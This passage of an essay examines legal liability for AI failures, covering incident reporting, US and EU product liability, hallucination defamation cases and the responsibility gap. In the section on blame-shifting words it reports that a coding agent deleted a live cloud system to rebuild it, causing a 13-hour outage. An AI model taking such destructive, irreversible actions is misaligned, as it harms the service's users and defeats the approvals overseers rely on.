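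Harm-based reporting still requires some judgement about causes, because someone has to decide whether the system led to the harm. If a classifier misses a melanoma that every doctor would also have missed, it is unclear how much difference the classifier made. Harm-based reporting also leaves out harm that is small for each person. A skin classifier's false alarms might each lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but none would be a serious incident. And an engineer cannot tell from a list of injuries whether to replace a file, collect more data or withdraw the product.

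Classifying incidents by cause guides repair, but it also gives companies an incentive to call errors expected. Suppose two makers sell the same classifier, which detects 92% of melanomas. One maker promises 95% detection on its label, and the other promises 85%. Only the first maker's program falls short of its specification. The second maker can therefore argue that it has no malfunctions to report, although its patients are no safer. The reporting rule by itself favours makers that promise less, though regulators and customers may penalise them for it.

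EU law on laboratory tests contains a good partial remedy. Makers may skip separate reports for each "expected erroneous result" only if they have documented and quantified such results in advance. They must also monitor how often these results occur and report any significant increase. A maker who wants to call an error expected therefore has to commit to a number, and later errors can show that the number was wrong. The rule would not catch a maker who set the number too high, so somebody independent should check it before the product goes on sale.

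It is probably best to require companies to report incidents that cause harm or a serious risk of it, and to record the cause separately after an investigation. The entry for the cause should allow "unknown", and where the stakes are high, someone outside the company should also contribute to it. Aviation has worked roughly this way for decades. An accident leads to an investigation whether or not a part broke, and the investigators then publish their findings about the cause, which other airlines can use.

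## Who is at fault

Even when investigators know why a skin classifier missed a melanoma, the patient may have to go to court to find out who must pay. Product liability law makes the maker of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes. In the United States, a claimant's chances of winning depend partly on whether the product was made incorrectly or was made correctly from a bad design.

### Kinds of defect

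American claimants usually allege a manufacturing defect, a design defect or a failure to warn, as Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* explains. The American Law Institute, whose legal summaries courts often follow, defined all three in 1998. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took every possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A failure to warn is the lack of a reasonable warning that would have reduced such a risk. The starter motor with missing teeth has a manufacturing defect, and the gas cooker that scorches floors has a design defect.

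Taking care is no defence to a claim about a manufacturing defect. For a design defect, the claimant usually has to show that the alternative was worth its cost, which in the simplest version means that

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the safer design, P is the probability of the injury it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that an unnecessary biopsy costs €300 and a missed cancer does harm worth €20,000. When Vollmer and colleagues lowered the cut-off for close-up photographs, the program raised 7 more false alarms, which would cost €2,100, and found 18 more cancers, which would save €360,000. A maker who sold the program for close-ups with the old cut-off would find that choice hard to defend.

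Now suppose that the clinic's copy of the model is identical, bit for bit, to the one training produced. A manufacturing-defect claim then looks weak, because courts ask what the product departed from. In 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected such a claim because the plaintiffs had not explained how the product deviated from "the intended design or result", but it let their design-defect claim proceed.

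Claimants could use the words "or result" to argue that every melanoma a classifier misses is a deviation from the intended result, since no maker intends a miss. Each miss would similarly count as a malfunction under Baker's definition. But makers rarely intend the harm that a bad design does, either, so this reading would make every design defect a manufacturing defect too, and no claimant would ever have to propose an alternative design. California's courts also compare a product with other supposedly identical units, and the classifier passes that test.

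An intact model therefore falls most naturally under design defect. The alternative design can be a different cut-off, target or set of training examples, such as one that includes the 2% of CoinRun levels in which Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. It does not have to be a different list of parameters, which no claimant could write down. There is at least one exception. If a developer trains ten models, picks the best and ships the worst by mistake, every customer receives the same file, and that file departs from the intended design.

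### Inferring a defect from a failure

Claimants often cannot say what was wrong with a product, especially if the accident destroyed it. Under the malfunction doctrine, American courts may infer a defect from the way the product failed. The American Law Institute's version requires that the incident be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and that other causes not fully account for it. For example, a driver whose steering wheel comes off in a new car does not have to prove which part was defective.

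The doctrine works well for steering wheels because properly fastened ones almost never come off. Suppose one new car in 10,000 has a badly fastened steering wheel, and that one in 100 of those wheels comes off, compared with one in a billion properly fastened wheels. If a wheel comes off, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that someone fastened it badly.

A classifier that works properly, by contrast, still makes mistakes every week. In the earlier example of 10,000 clinics, a single error raised the chance of a fault to only 9% when 1% of deployments were faulty, but to 71% after a risky update, when perhaps 20% were faulty. An American civil claimant normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Courts do not decide cases on these probabilities alone, but a patient who can show that the maker had just changed the software has a much better argument than one who can show only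 a wrong classification.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, drew a related distinction for self-driving cars in 2017. If the hardware fails, or a programming error makes the car's operating system malfunction, the maker is strictly liable. If the car crashes while the system is fully functioning, Geistfeld would judge the design by the whole fleet's record rather than the circumstances of that crash, since one system in effect drives every car. The design is reasonably safe if testing before sale shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional cars. The maker must also warn buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing the annual cost of insuring the car.

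Fleet data are the right evidence for a baseline error rate, but an average can hide who gets hurt. Suppose that over the same distance, conventional cars injure 90 occupants and 10 cyclists, while self-driving cars injure 30 occupants and 20 cyclists. The self-driving cars injure half as many people overall but twice as many cyclists. Geistfeld partly anticipates this problem by allowing a negligence claim against a manufacturer whose design treats bystanders worse than customers.

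It is harder to say when a learned system is fully functioning. If a programmer reverses two colour channels, that is a programming error, and Geistfeld's strict liability would apply even though every copy contains the error. But if a network mistakes a woman with a bicycle for a parked vehicle, there may be no faulty line of code, and no specification that would settle whether the network has malfunctioned or has reached the limit of its ability. A court would probably have to treat this as a design case.

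### The European test

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies one test to all defects. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The directive applies to products that makers place on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

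According to the explanatory recitals in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2024), software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Victims can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own.

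Under this test, a product can be defective even if it is working perfectly. The recitals say that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm, courts must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. A patient could argue that a melanoma detector is such a product.

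Two further EU rules bear on the distinction between types and tokens. A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of a model version are nearly identical, so a patient who proves a defect in one copy could help everyone whose clinic ran that version. The second rule is that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. This is more lenient than the view of Floridi and colleagues, who hold that a harmful side effect can become a misfunction once a safer alternative is easy to get.

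#### Proof and the state of the art

Malfunction matters in the directive mainly because it can make a defect easier to prove. Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But courts must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. They must also presume one if the maker withholds evidence it has to disclose, or has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

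A maker can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was in the maker's control. The maker is judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible, even if it was unaware of that knowledge. Member states may exclude this defence, but new exclusions must be limited to specific kinds of product.

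The defence that a defect could not have been discovered is hard to reconcile with the plea that an error was expected. A maker who has measured a classifier's miss rate cannot also say that nobody could have discovered that it misses melanomas. The maker might answer that the defect was something narrower, such as a tendency to fail on one rare type of lesion, which no test had revealed. Much will depend on how specifically courts describe a defect, because almost any strange error by a neural network was undiscoverable if described very specifically, but hardly any was if described broadly.

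### Whether a confident false answer is an obvious malfunction

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, and the patient ends up in hospital. The patient's lawyer could argue that the chatbot malfunctioned because it was supposed to give correct information and did not.

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. According to the recitals, making a claimant prove a defect is needlessly burdensome when its existence is "undisputed". Unlike a sound bottle, which does not explode, an undamaged language model does produce false answers, as the mathematics of pretraining would lead one to expect. Its maker will therefore dispute that a false answer shows a defect. A false answer also looks like a true one, and often only an expert can tell them apart. The overdose may be an obvious *error* once a pharmacist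 has seen it without being an obvious malfunction.

The maker's argument may not cover extreme errors. The standard is the safety that the public may expect, and the public may reasonably expect a chatbot never to recommend certain drug doses, whatever its average error rate. A court could therefore decide that no acceptable system would make such errors, though it seems unlikely to decide this about ordinary hallucinations.

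Such patients would do better to rely on the rule for technically complex cases. The court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how the system works to show that proof would be too difficult. So the patient would not have to claim that the chatbot malfunctioned, and could argue instead that its design was probably unsafe, for example because it gave doses without checking them against a list.

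The patient's claim faces an earlier obstacle, because the recitals also say that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for aches and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the wrong advice was not part of the paper as a physical object. A chatbot's maker will compare the overdose to the column. The patient can reply that a newspaper prints someone else's advice, whereas the software itself generated the dose, and that the directive covers damage that software causes "through its execution". The patient's argument seems stronger, but no court has yet applied the new directive to such a case.

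### Known errors and warnings in court

The leading American case about a hallucination was a defamation claim. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the court's three separate grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover.

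The court decided the first ground because of the warnings Riehl had received. He had seen several, knew that ChatGPT sometimes produced made-up information, and had established within 90 minutes that it had done so in this case.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a system it knew would hallucinate. The court, quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, answered that a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Otherwise OpenAI would be liable for every false output no matter how much care it took, which would amount to strict liability. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts industry-leading.

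The court was right that a known error rate does not prove negligence, since every newspaper knows it will print some mistakes. But a later claimant could offer the evidence that Walters lacked. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers and only a seventh of its right ones. A court could ask why a company had not used a check like this for accusations of crime. Goldman also points out that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it.

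A year later, a German court reached a very different result when the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable in a preliminary ruling on 28 May 2026 (Zeller, *German Court Rules That Google Is Liable for False Statements*). Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked some publishers to fraudulent practices. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results*, the system had confused them with other companies. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because only Google influences the algorithms that produce it.

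Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument, according to Connor of Deutsche Welle, and found that nothing in the summary indicated it might be unreliable. It ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal. A commentary published by UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, describes the ruling as a blow to the excuse that a hallucination is "just some technical bug".

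The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Riehl was a single reader who knew the claim was false, whereas anyone who searched for the publishers could see the summary. Walters had to prove fault to win damages, while a German court can generally order someone to stop making a false statement without finding that they were careless. Still, the Munich court held Google responsible for the statement without asking whether anything had malfunctioned. Tedone doubts that disclaimers will remain effective as people rely on AI more.

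#### A chatbot as a product

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the design of a chatbot app after her teenage son, who had become dependent on its characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed nearly all her claims to proceed. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the court explicitly rejected the defendants' argument that software cannot be a product. It treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from the ideas its characters expressed. It also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

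One alleged defect was that the characters seemed too human, which led the boy to read too much into their messages. The developers presumably wanted the characters to seem human, and nobody alleged that the app had broken down. The court also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, since she claimed that Google had helped build its models into the app. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the design was defective.

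More cases are pending. In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). His suit comes closer than *Walters* to testing liability for a false answer, because he claims a physical injury. In a Florida federal court, OpenAI faces three suits over a mass shooting and argues that ChatGPT cannot be a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

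Under American law, developers generally owe no compensation for purely economic harm from bad code unless a contract provides for it (Musser, 2025, *Software Torts and Software Contracts*). Most reform proposals would make them liable only for vulnerabilities that hackers exploit. The security company CrowdStrike would therefore not be liable for the faulty update that caused widespread computer failures in 2024, because no hacker was involved, although commentators largely agree that the company cut corners. Musser would instead treat software development as a profession with malpractice standards, owed mainly to the developer's own customers. A court would then examine how carefully the developers worked, which is often easier to establish than whether a trained model malfunctioned.

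### The responsibility gap

Courts can make a company pay without deciding that anyone deserves blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that for learning machines there may be nobody to blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee its behaviour and control it.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it follows, and neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
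3. So in some cases neither of them is responsible.
4. The machine is not responsible either.

Society must then give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap. De Haas and Houkes's doubts about complete control would extend this worry to ordinary software.

The second step is the weak point. Matthias had in mind machines that keep learning while in use, but a skin classifier's parameters usually stay fixed, so its makers can test the same model that the clinic will use. The clinic can also predict how many melanomas the classifier will miss, even though it can't predict which ones. If it buys a classifier that finds 92% of melanomas and expects to see 50 of them a year, it can expect about four misses. Someone decided that this number was acceptable and can be asked to explain that decision.

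Normal operation can therefore strengthen the case against the clinic. The clinic had reason to expect the four misses, whereas it would have had no reason to expect an error if a cosmic ray had corrupted the file despite every reasonable precaution.

People can accept a risk without doing wrong, however. Surgeons know that some patients will die during surgery, and we don't blame them for every death. If nurses without the program would have missed ten melanomas a year, buying it was a good decision. But the clinic owes its patients a reason for accepting the remaining misses. Suppose that a second photograph after three months would cost €10 for each of its 1,000 patients and catch two of the four missed cancers in time. That is €5,000 per cancer, and a clinic that knew this would find it hard to justify doing nothing.

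Part of the responsibility gap remains, because nobody could have chosen to accept a kind of error that nobody had imagined. This excuse no longer holds once the error is known. Developers who train agents today cannot fairly claim to be surprised when an agent runs past a coin, as the first developers to see it could. Cases where so many people contributed that no one of them seems responsible are different, because each may still be responsible for a part.

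### Words that shift the blame

In Scientific American, Hicks, Humphries and Slater give a further reason to avoid the word "hallucination". They warn that attributing agency to chatbots may shift blame away from the people who program and use them. They mention a lawyer who got into trouble in 2023 for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT did not have to malfunction to invent the cases, and the lawyer could have looked them up.

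The worry is plausible, but the paper does not test whether readers who see the word blame developers less. Its own term, "bullshit", may not avoid the problem either, because it normally implies a bullshitter, and the nearest candidate is the chatbot.

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the word "autonomous". People choose a machine's objectives and permissions, so a company that attributes a failure to autonomous behaviour only seems to have explained it. In the paper's example, Amazon's coding agent Kiro had to fix a defect in a cloud service in December 2025. It deleted the live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage in mainland China. Amazon blamed "user error", because an engineer's permissions were too broad.

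Medsker and Virmani see the engineer as a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. They say no human could have prevented the failure, which may be true of the moment when the agent acted. But they also report that Amazon required two people to approve such changes and had never extended that rule to AI agents. Whoever was in charge of the rule could have prevented the outage.

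Companies have tried to blame the machine more directly. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$812.

*Not the machine's fault* (2025) describes AI failures as misuse of computation, which places the fault in how people have used computers. This description fits systems given impossible tasks, such as programs meant to recognise criminals by their faces. It fits a corrupted file less well, because the clinic may have been using the right program for the right purpose. The word "misuse" can also mislead, because it tends to make people think of the user, and the nurse who took the photograph may be the person with the least power to prevent the error.

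"Malfunction" is not neutral either, since it suggests that the product failed and no one was at fault. It is safer for an incident report to name the decision that led to the harm and the person or company that made it.

### Who could have saved the patient

For the melanoma the program classified as benign, that decision differs among the four cases. The table assumes the maker sold the program as a melanoma detector.

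| Case | Likely legal category | Who could most easily have prevented the harm | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Swapped channels | Programming error | The developer | Run stored photographs through the old and new versions before releasing the update |
| (b) Unfamiliar camera | Failure to warn, or a design that accepts any image | The clinic if the maker had listed the suitable cameras, otherwise the developer | Test the camera first, or make the program reject its images |
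| (c) Threshold | Probably no defect | The clinic | Have a doctor examine lesions with borderline scores |
| (d) Referral | Design defect | The developer | Check the model against biopsies of lesions that doctors would not have referred |

The swapped channels are the easiest case. The nurse saw a normal-looking result and had no reason to doubt it. Under the EU directive, the maker cannot argue that the defect arose after the sale, because it remains liable for updates within its control. If the clinic's technicians wrote the code that loads the images, the clinic is responsible instead.

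In the camera case, more than one party may be at fault. A nurse who used a phone despite knowing that the program was unsuitable for phone pictures shares the blame. But the directive counts foreseeable misuse as part of a product's use, and a third party's mistake does not reduce what a liable maker owes the patient. A maker who can foresee phone pictures should therefore make the program reject them, since a warning in the manual may not be enough.

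In the threshold case, the developer could have prevented this particular miss with a lower cut-off, but that would have caused more false alarms for other patients. If the cut-off was sensible, this one miss was no reason to lower it, and perhaps nobody is to blame. The clinic is still responsible for what happened next. A nurse who says the lesion is certainly harmless, instead of telling the patient to come back if it changes, has not allowed for the known error rate.

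The developer has the weakest defence in the referral case, even though the program did exactly what its training rewarded. In 2022, Chang and colleagues described the problem of labelling untested patients as negative, so a developer who released such a model later could not claim that the defect was undiscoverable. The clinic could have asked where the training labels came from, but the nurse and the patient had no way to find out.
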